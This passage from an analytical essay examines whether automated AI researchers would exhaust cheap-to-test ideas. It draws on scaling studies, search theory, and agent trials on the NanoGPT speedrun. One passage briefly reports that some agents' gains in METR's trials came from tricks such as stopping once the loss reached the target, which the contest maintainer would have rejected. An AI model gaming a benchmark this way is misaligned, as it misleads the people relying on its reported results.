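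The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain from replacing an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, with a modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the first transformers, the product was 3.55, while the measured gain was 1.33 using fitted curves and 2.7 using individual training runs. Even with the higher estimate, multiplying gains from separate ablations seems to exaggerate progress. An older component may perform worse in a system built for its replacement than it did alongside the components it was developed with.

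With generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and one further change in architecture, the total came to about 76. The 22,000 to be explained is about 290 times as large.

To look for gains that grow with scale, they then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted power laws to the results. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. This means that the transformer's gain over the LSTM, f, grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9 at a loss that the LSTM needed about 10^16 operations to reach, and 29 at a lower loss that took the LSTM about a hundred times as much compute.

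The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern one that Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as scale-independent. This is only approximately true. If the difference between the exponents is real, the gain grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.8 over six such increases.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the training data 3.5 times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. Developers call the newer rule Chinchilla scaling, after a model that DeepMind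 trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by assuming that the newer rule is correct, without training new models.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they use as the scale of a notable model in 2023, gives these results:

| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 |
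| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. Tillman thinks even this may be too low. The largest supposedly scale-independent gain, a factor of 2, comes from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its network for each word. Tillman cites two studies that found larger gains, one a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grew with scale.

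The 88% counts the whole gain from the transformer, including the part already present in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 operations would have been about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. On their figures, about seven of the 11.7 doublings, or a little over 60%, depended on training larger models.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^18 operations, so the curves extend more than four orders of magnitude beyond the data, which Ho calls "heroically extrapolating". If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the measured one, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at the loss measured at 10^16 operations. Fixing the curves in a less favourable way widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million. The central figures have also changed. The ICML 2026 abstract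 gives a total gain of 6,930 and a scale-dependent share close to 90%. The share has been much more stable than the total, and the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the sensitivity tests.

Measured software progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design and differ only in training compute. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all compared with ordinary transformers.

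### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

An earlier project reached a similar conclusion from much thinner evidence. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several changes on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that they classed as compute-independent were rotary position embedding, FlashAttention and layer normalization (which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range), and together these gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 or more from compute-dependent advances, and guesses that those advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical effect.

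The first number comes from an experiment, while the second comes from published papers, and its upper end is the estimate for the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, explains the calculation. In one translation test, the basic transformer beat an ensemble, a group of older models that translate together, with about 1/23 of the ensemble's training compute. In another, a larger transformer performed about as well as an ensemble that had used 52 times as much. An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train as a single model, so both comparisons overstate the transformer's advantage. Even the larger transformer used only 2.3 × 10^19 operations, so the evidence for a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency came from runs that are tiny by today's standards.

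The later version also reports tests on two model sizes, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Classed as | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
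| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the last two rows as support for their classification because both changes did better in the larger model, but neither change helped at either size. The gains labelled independent fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, although a scale-independent gain should not shrink like this. The experiment covers too narrow a range to settle whether the classification is right, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, long before the models had finished learning.

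Sanderson and colleagues correct the earlier confusion between how much an advance helps and the resources needed to test it. They say that "compute-dependent" describes where the largest benefits appear, and that researchers may well discover such advances in small experiments.

Multi-query attention shows how much a test's result can depend on what it measures. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others, using many parallel units called heads. To write each new word, the model needs stored data about all the earlier ones. In multi-query attention the heads share this data, so a model with 16 heads stores a sixteenth as much. This is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run. In the original 2019 experiments, the time to generate each word fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed hardly changed.

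Sanderson and colleagues tested multi-query attention by its effect on training loss, where nobody had expected a benefit. The result is little evidence about whether the idea needs scale, and no evidence about whether testing it takes much compute. An engineer can calculate the memory saving at any size with simple arithmetic, and a short run would show how much quality a small model loses, so a test of the intended benefit would have taken little compute from the start. Ordinary training loss also leaves out most of the benefit of sparse attention, which is mainly used to reduce the compute needed to process very long texts.

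### Better data

Both projects looked mainly at algorithms, but much of what analysts measure as software progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but also sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Ho finds the argument partly persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

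In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have probably brought a less than tenfold gain. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that the estimate is consistent with the saving.

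Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training models on different combinations of recipe and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Here too the gains did not multiply. They put the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold gain that 12.0 × 3.7 would give.

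This conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it may seem to. They measured loss on a fixed body of text, which is a poor way to detect the benefits of better data. Their largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, while Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and Han also warn that their runs were too small to show many scale-dependent improvements, and that some changes to the model were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

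If data explains much of past progress, a larger share of that progress came from ideas that are cheap to test. For example, a researcher can filter a text dataset in a new way, train two small models and compare their scores. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do this kind of work by trial and error.

However, the results may not carry over to large runs. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. Tillman cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. A reliable test of a filter may therefore need a much larger run than the one that first made it look good.

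Two other kinds of data improvement do not fit neatly into either category. Text that human experts write to order may take little compute to test, but a laboratory has to pay for it and wait for it. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the large model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, and does much less to raise the best performance a laboratory can get from its largest run.

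### The transformer and Chinchilla

The transformer is the clearest case of a gain that grows with scale, and by most measures it was cheap to test. Gundlach and colleagues found it well ahead of the LSTM at 10^16 operations, and they detected that its lead was growing with experiments that took three days on eight 2017-model chips. They could not tell whether the gain at 2023 scale would be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands. But a laboratory choosing between the two designs would not need that estimate, because the transformer was already better in small runs and improving faster with scale.

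Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes, so which architecture leads in small tests may depend on the task. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers. The transformers that companies use today also include many later refinements, some of which may have needed larger tests.

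Chinchilla scaling is a better candidate for an idea that is expensive to test. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the gain over Kaplan's rule is about 1.01x for a run of 10^19 operations, 1.2x at 10^20 and 7x at 10^23. A direct comparison at 10^19 would have shown almost no difference. The test also needs many runs, because it has to find the best balance between model size and data at each of several scales. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of large runs.

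*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also complicates this account, tracing much of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which convert words into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. This distorted the trend at the small sizes they studied.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced Kaplan's incorrect rule with models of similar size. It then removed the discrepancy with the Chinchilla rule by correcting three things: the compute counted for the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the optimizer settings at each size. Careful work at about Kaplan's scale could therefore have produced something close to the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind used far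 more compute to find. Porian and colleagues already knew the right answer, so their success does not prove that researchers in 2020 would have found it, but it does suggest that the compute needed to test an idea depends partly on skill.

An idea is therefore expensive to test when small runs, analysed as well as researchers know how, cannot show whether to adopt it. This happens when a gain appears only above a certain size and nothing in smaller runs hints at it, but not when the gain grows smoothly from a visible start. Training models to reason may be an example. Tillman notes that this training rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to find any has nothing to learn from. Researchers can still measure how often models of different sizes succeed without the training, and might use that to guess when it will begin to work.

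### Ideas that nobody has found yet

The known ideas are a biased sample of all ideas. Barnett's list contains only those that researchers thought of, had enough compute to test and then adopted. In 2020 no laboratory could have tested an idea that needed a run of 10^25 operations. A list of past successes would therefore contain mostly ideas that took little compute to test, even if ideas that need large runs were plentiful. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may hurt performance in small runs but help in large ones. If researchers discarded some of these after a single small experiment, those algorithms would be missing from every dataset discussed here.

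The history shows that fixing compute would remove one source of past progress, however much compute the remaining ideas take to test. Some methods that laboratories already use yield larger gains as training runs grow, and those gains would stop increasing if the runs stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Tillman estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months with the actual growth in runs. This is a reason to expect lower returns as soon as compute is fixed, whereas the fall expected from depletion would come later.

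Tillman, like Davidson and Houlden, supposes that each larger scale opens a new pool of ideas. The number of ideas in earlier pools is weak evidence of how many remain in the pool at today's scale, so accounting for this dependence on scale could either lower or raise a forecast of progress under fixed compute.

Past successes also don't give a useful ratio of cheap to expensive ideas. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to just two changes, one cheap to test and the other expensive as DeepMind tested it. A better estimate would need records of ideas that failed in small runs and that someone later tried in large ones. Barnett's sources are published papers, which mostly omit such failures.

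## Why automated researchers would take the cheap gains first

The depletion argument assumes that automated researchers work through cheap-to-test ideas before expensive ones. A laboratory could instead use its chips to test the ideas with the largest possible gains first. Economists have studied this kind of choice as a search problem, in which each option has an uncertain reward that costs money to discover.

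### Pandora's rule

Weitzman (1979) solved a simple version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open, how long opening it takes and the odds of each possible prize. She opens one box at a time and can stop at any point, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

Weitzman proved that Pandora should give each box a score, which he called its reservation price. This is the size of a prize already in hand that would make her indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. She should open the box with the highest score next, and stop once she holds a prize bigger than every remaining score. If a box contains a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c and takes no time, then

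reservation price = R − c / p

If all the prizes are equal, this ranks the boxes by their chance of success per dollar.

Suppose a laboratory has two ideas for a new optimizer and can use only one of them. Testing the cheap idea costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of yielding a gain worth $10 million, so its score is 10 − 1/0.5, or 8. Testing the expensive idea costs $4 million and has a 25% chance of yielding a gain worth $20 million, so its score is 20 − 4/0.25, or 4. The laboratory therefore tests the cheap idea first and nets $4.5 million on average, compared with $4 million in the opposite order.

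If a success with the expensive idea is worth $30 million instead, its score rises to 14 and it goes first. A gain that large would be worth trying for even after the cheap idea had succeeded, so a laboratory that began with the cheap idea would always pay for both tests. If it begins with the expensive idea, it can skip the cheap test when the expensive one succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The average profit is then $6.5 million, against $6.25 million in the opposite order, even though the expensive idea would make less on its own ($3.5 million, against $4 million for the cheap one).

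In a similar example from Weitzman, one of two research projects costs more, takes twice as long and has an 80% chance of producing nothing, but it should still go first because its best outcome is so good. The tendency to take cheap ideas first therefore has clear exceptions.

### When gains add up

Most improvements to AI can be used together. A laboratory can use a faster kernel and a better data filter in the same training run and keep the gains from both. Pandora's rule does not account for this. If experiment compute is limited and each test uses a small part of it, it is reasonable to rank ideas by expected gain per chip-hour.

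Suppose testing a new data filter takes 10,000 chip-hours and has a 10% chance of a 7% gain, which is a tenth of a doubling. The expected gain is 0.01 doublings, or one doubling per million chip-hours. An architecture test that takes 1.2 million chip-hours would need an expected gain of more than 1.2 doublings to be worth running first. If its chance of success is one in five, a success would have to yield more than six doublings, or more than a 64-fold gain. Among the changes Gundlach and colleagues measured, only the move to the transformer was that large.

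As the good filter ideas run out, the architecture test needs a smaller gain to go first. Once only one in a hundred of the remaining filter ideas works, a 1.5-fold gain is enough. A laboratory that follows this rule starts with cheap tests and turns to expensive ones when the remaining cheap tests are no longer worth running first.

Two features of automated research strengthen this tendency. Weitzman notes that if a project yields benefits before the search ends, it can be best to start with something cheap and safe, even if its benefits are modest. In a feedback loop, those benefits also speed up the rest of the search. Delay also lowers a box's score, especially when the interest rate is high. When software improves quickly, delay reduces the value of a result in much the same way, since the system under test may be out of date by the time a ten-day run ends.

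A test is worth running earlier if researchers can also learn about other ideas from it. Weitzman thought this plausible but found no simple rule for it. The work behind Chinchilla scaling, for example, took a lot of compute but helped developers plan later training runs.

### Ranking ideas without knowing their value

These rules assume that researchers can estimate how likely an idea is to work and how much it would help. AI agents are not yet very good at this.

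*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments, forecast the results and rank the proposals. Other agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one AI auditors valued most, but not measurably more likely than the first experiment the model had written down. About 44% of the proposals matched lists of obvious follow-ups, and only 5% opened a new direction.

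Poor judgement of this kind makes automated researchers more likely to start with the ideas that take the least compute to test. A laboratory usually knows how much compute a test will take long before it knows how valuable the idea is. If all the candidates look about equally promising, ranking them by expected gain per chip-hour is the same as ranking them by how few chip-hours they need.

Small pilot experiments can also help researchers decide which large ones to run, so even an idea that needs a large experiment may begin with a small one. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts which of an agent's candidate solutions is most promising. It raised the agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when it could run small pilots first.

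For now, people decide which ideas to test first. Kanke cites an assessment in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty give a different reason to expect early gains followed by a slowdown. Cunningham and Shetty compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The gains still on the tree, as a share of the total, are

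gains remaining = q × e^(−a × x − h × y) + (1 − q) × e^(−h × y)

Here q is the share of gains within the agents' reach (λ in Cunningham and Shetty's notation), x is spending on agents and y is spending on people. The rates a and h measure how fast agents and people find gains per dollar. The first term covers the gains that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. The exponentials mean that each extra dollar removes a fixed proportion of the gains still within reach.

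If q × a is greater than h, the laboratory should start with agents. It should switch to people when another dollar would achieve the same with either, which happens when spending on agents reaches

x* = (1 / a) × ln[q × (a − h) / ((1 − q) × h)]

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the gains. With spending in millions of dollars, let a be 1 and h be 0.1, so that agents find the gains within their reach ten times as fast as people do. The switch then comes at ln(6), or about $1.8 million. By then the agents have collected a third of all the gains. People alone would have had to spend $4.1 million to collect as much. The table shows the share of all gains collected under three policies.

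| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Agents, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10 million | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $20 million | 40% | 86% | 89% |

Agents make gains faster than people working alone at first, but they level off sooner. People overtake them at about $5.1 million of spending, and agents never get past 40% of the total gains, however much more is spent. The first million dollars spent on agents yields 25% of the total, the second 9% and the third 3%. Running the same agent again also brings much less than the first run did.

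When people take over from the agents, each million dollars spent yields about 10% of the remaining gains, just as it would have if no agent had worked on the problem. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of models to bring a one-time jump without changing the pace of the work that follows. Overall progress may still look smooth, because new models come out often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

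METR (2026) defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which agents and people make equal progress. It measured this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. The agents in its July 2026 trials had horizons from zero to $3,000, even though it had spent more than $10,000. This fits the predicted levelling off, but METR considers its estimate of the human cost highly uncertain and its set-up for the agents inefficient.

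### When the agents' reach grows

In the version described so far, the agents' reach is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens when agents work on AI itself and the gains they harvest make the next generation more capable. Each generation takes everything within its reach, and the next generation's reach depends on the total harvest so far:

next reach = b × (total harvest − minimum harvest)

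The minimum harvest is the progress needed before agents are any use at all, and b measures how much each further gain extends their reach. Progress sustains itself without human input if

b × (density of gains just above the present reach) > 1

Suppose that harvesting 1% of all gains extends the agents' reach by half a point, and that each further point of reach contains another 3% of all gains. A one-point rise in reach then lets the agents harvest 3% more, which extends their reach by 1.5 points. The rises keep getting larger, with the next two being 2.25 and about 3.4 points.

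If the agents then come to a sparser part of the tree, where each point of reach contains only 1% of the gains, each rise would be half the size of the one before. The next rises would be about 1.7, 0.8 and 0.4 points, and the agents' reach would never grow by more than 3.4 points in total. To get further, they would need another source of progress, such as human discoveries that increase the total harvest. If the sparse part extends beyond that 3.4-point limit, the agents cannot reach the gains above it on their own, even if there are plenty.

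Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept. Nobody has measured b or the density of gains.

### Ability and test cost

The apple-picking model and the depletion argument both predict quick early gains and slow later ones, but for different reasons. In the apple-picking model, the agents stop because they cannot find the remaining gains, whereas in the depletion argument they may have plenty of good ideas but lack the chips to test them. Cunningham and Shetty say their model treats progress as purely a matter of thinking and leaves out the scarcity of compute for experiments.

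One could include the cost of experiments in x, as METR does when it measures spending. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most of its runs, even though the contest's training runs take less than two minutes. More expensive tests would then lower a, the rate at which agents find gains, but would not change q, their reach. The equation uses a single rate for every gain within reach, so it cannot represent agents finishing the ideas that are cheap to test and then slowing down on the expensive ones.

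The two limits also have different remedies. In the apple-picking model, more capable AI would extend the agents' reach, but more chips would not. If AI could do everything that human researchers do, q would be 1 and agents would no longer level off below people. Even then, chips for large experiments could remain scarce, unless the more capable agents needed fewer.

Better researchers could reduce the need for testing only to the extent that ideas are predictable. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares innovation to searching a landscape for its best point. If the value of each point is an independent random draw, intelligence hardly helps, and the number of tests limits progress. If the landscape has an underlying pattern, a clever searcher can use a few observations to predict the values of distant points.

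Agents' limited ability and the cost of testing often hold back the same kinds of work. Cunningham and Shetty think that pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, is relatively hard for agents to improve, partly because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Researchers may therefore have to think deeply instead of trying many things. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help more where results are cheap to check, as in running finished models efficiently, than where they are expensive to check, as in designing architectures. METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

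*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some direct evidence that feedback affects ability. Models designed experiments for eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the scoring method and the practice scores that the models normally received. The experiments took no more compute than before, but Claude Opus 5.0's compute efficiency relative to experts who had kept their scores fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

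The limits separate when an idea is hard to think of but easy to check, or the reverse:

| | Cheap to test | Expensive to test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to think of | Adjusting an optimizer's settings | Finding the best balance between model size and data |
| Hard to think of | The Muon optimizer | A new architecture that helps only in very large runs |

Muon was hard to come up with but takes little compute to test. It came from original human research on the NanoGPT speedrun and cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, so a researcher could see the benefit within half an hour. If agents failed to find ideas like Muon, a lack of chips for large experiments could hardly be the reason.

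TasteVal looks at first like evidence of this failure. Each attempt used one chip for at most 40 hours, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. But when Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 final submissions by 18 models, it found no newly invented components in them or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

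However, the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. About 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a known component. The time limit or the tasks may have discouraged invention, so the result does not show that agents are less able than people to invent methods. Both agents and experts can still make progress mainly by recombining known methods, even when every test is cheap.

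### A laboratory can fund both

A well-run laboratory would divide its resources so that the last dollar spent on each area of research brought the same return, which would mean starting some expensive tests before finishing all the cheap ones. Cunningham and Shetty similarly assume that the returns to human labour are roughly equal across different parts of AI development. Laboratories already seem to pay for both kinds of test. Epoch AI attributes the leading companies' heavy spending on experiments to the many plausible research directions and the need to learn which ideas work at scale.

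Although this objection is right about the order in which tests begin, automation would speed up tests that need little compute far more than tests that need a lot. Suppose a laboratory has enough experiment compute for 50 architecture tests a year, at 1.2 million chip-hours each. Its human researchers run 25 of these and 10,000 kernel tests at 0.1 chip-hours each, and use the remaining compute for other experiments. Automation then multiplies research labour by a thousand. Ten million kernel tests a year would take a million chip-hours, less than one architecture test. But the number of architecture tests could at most double, and only if the laboratory gave up nearly all its other experiments.

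If the kernel ideas would have lasted the human researchers 50 years, the automated researchers could get through them in 18 days, ignoring duplicated effort. A 50-year supply of architecture ideas would last them at least 25 years. The laboratory started both programmes on the same day and never had to postpone an architecture test to make room for kernels. The kernel ideas would run out sooner because kernel research had been short of labour, which the automated researchers supplied, while architecture research was short of chips.

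The depletion argument therefore requires only that automated researchers use up the cheap-to-test ideas much sooner than the expensive ones, even if they test some of both from the start. Expensive tests would produce gains throughout, so once the cheap ideas ran out, progress would slow to the pace those tests could support. The slowdown would be small if expensive tests had produced most of the gains all along. It would also be gradual if test costs were spread evenly between very cheap and very expensive, since the ideas in between would run out one group after another.

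## Whether the cheap ideas run out or are replenished

Progress would start fast and then slow down only if cheaply testable ideas ran out faster than new ones appeared. A few public experiments offer evidence on this because they tracked how much AI agents gained as they ran hundreds or thousands of small tests.

### Depletion and ceilings

Depletion means the yield per test falls while the researcher's skill stays the same. The yield is the share of tests that succeed multiplied by the average gain from a success. Suppose an agent's first thousand tests of changes to an optimizer produce 30 improvements of 0.5% each, and its next thousand produce 10 improvements of 0.3% each. The yield has fallen from 15% per thousand tests to 3%. The yield per chip-hour has fallen even further, because smaller gains take more repeat runs to distinguish from noise.

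The definition holds skill constant because a change in skill can hide depletion. If a better agent ran the second thousand tests, it might also find 30 improvements of 0.5%, and the yield would look steady even though the easiest ideas were gone. An agent with very little skill might find nothing in either batch, however many ideas were left.

A ceiling limits the total gain, whoever does the research. A kernel running at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed, and an engineer can calculate that limit before anyone has an idea for reaching it. Nobody can calculate how many useful data filters remain untried, and the only sign that they are running out is that searches find fewer of them.

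Kernel research can suffer from both. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that raised the average score on a set of 235 kernels from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware. That closed 18% of the gap and left at most 0.246 for later work on those kernels to gain. A new architecture could avoid the limit by not using the operation, so the limit applies to individual operations and not to AI training as a whole.

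AlphaEvolve, the Google system that sped up a Gemini kernel by 23%, also found a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. Cunningham and Shetty report that the rule recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. A scheduler can recover only capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Neither the 23% nor the 0.7% shows what share of AlphaEvolve's attempts succeeded, because both are reported without the number of attempts.

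Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a fuller count in March 2026. In his "autoresearch" program, an agent changed the training code of a small language model, trained it for about five minutes on one H100, and kept the change if the model improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 tests. Together they made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster, an average of about half a per cent each. Most were small adjustments to existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, so their gains were due to luck.

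Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the result shows that an agent could find improvements that take little compute to test and that an expert had missed. But 20 successes in 700 tests is an average, so the success rate could have stayed steady or fallen to almost zero by the second day.

### Two years of human records

The longest public history comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants train a model to a fixed loss on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speed-up. In June 2026 Recursive reported that its automated system had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

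METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from and estimated how much labour they took. Until about January 2025, contestants mostly used techniques already published by other researchers, and each 1% improvement took roughly $200 of labour. After that, more of the ideas were original, and the labour cost of a 1% improvement rose about twelvefold, to about $2,500. The early figure excludes the cost of the original research, so the supply that ran out was of published techniques that nobody had yet tried in this code.

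The yield then stopped falling, and each 1% reduction in training time continued to take about 16 hours of work as the time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In the equation behind r, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate is also fragile because it relies on interviews with two contributors, who remembered spending 142 hours on six records, and on a language model's guesses about the rest.

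The two contributors also said that the remaining ideas were thinning out, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to keep the yield steady. If so, depletion as defined here did occur, and their growing skill concealed it.

By early 2026, AI systems had contributed to four of the 77 records, each time working with a person. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that two of these were improvements of about 1.2% and 0.9%, compared with 21% for Muon, a human invention. This comparison overstates the human advantage, because Muon was exceptional and most recent human records were also small. One of the AI systems found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

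### Agents left to work alone

Skill is easier to hold constant with an agent, because a lab can run the same model on the same problem for days. METR did this in the July 2026 trials behind its expenditure-horizon estimates. Six models each started from the speedrun's 78th record, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in repeated tests. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and gained around 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained around 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of those gains. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same improvement, so an extra dollar after $4,000 would bring about a quarter as much improvement as an extra dollar after $1,000.

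*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment from August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for training them. The company ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The model being trained and its data are fixed, and contestants improve the optimizer and its settings. The agents had eight chips, no internet access and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps.

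The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Prime Intellect also published each model's position after 24 hours, so the first day can be compared with the rest of the run.

| Model | Length of run (days) | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
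| Kimi K3 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |

All five slowed down. Fable 5 saved as many steps in the following week or so as it had on the first day, while Opus 4.8's yield fell by only about a quarter. The table probably exaggerates the drop, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that looked best after a day, which favours runs that had a lucky first day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point.

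Reducing the number of steps also does not necessarily reduce compute by the same proportion, because this version of the contest does not count how long each step takes. An optimizer that used 10% fewer steps but made each one 10% slower would save only about 1% of the time.

Part of the slowdown may come from poor research rather than a shortage of ideas. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate, and one of them often stopped runs before the result was clear. The company suspects that the agents abandoned some good directions this way, which would leave those ideas still worth testing. In the August experiment, weaker models also often rejected an idea after a single run or because of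 their own bugs.

### Whether people had already taken the cheap ideas

One objection to the depletion argument is that human researchers and the open-source community have already used up most of the cheap ideas, so automated researchers would have few left to test. Progress would then be slow throughout, with little early acceleration and no sharp fall afterwards, because the remaining ideas are mostly expensive to test.

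METR's trials support this to some extent. Its agents started from code that dozens of people, with help from a few AI systems, had already worked on, and $10,000 bought about as much progress as one or two typical human contributions. Prime Intellect cites another test, by the company Intology, in which agents given 2.7 days on the speedrun recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

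Holding compute fixed would strengthen the objection. Davidson and Houlden lower r when hardware stops growing because they think each new scale of hardware brings its own easy gains. If so, people may already have found most of those at the current scale.

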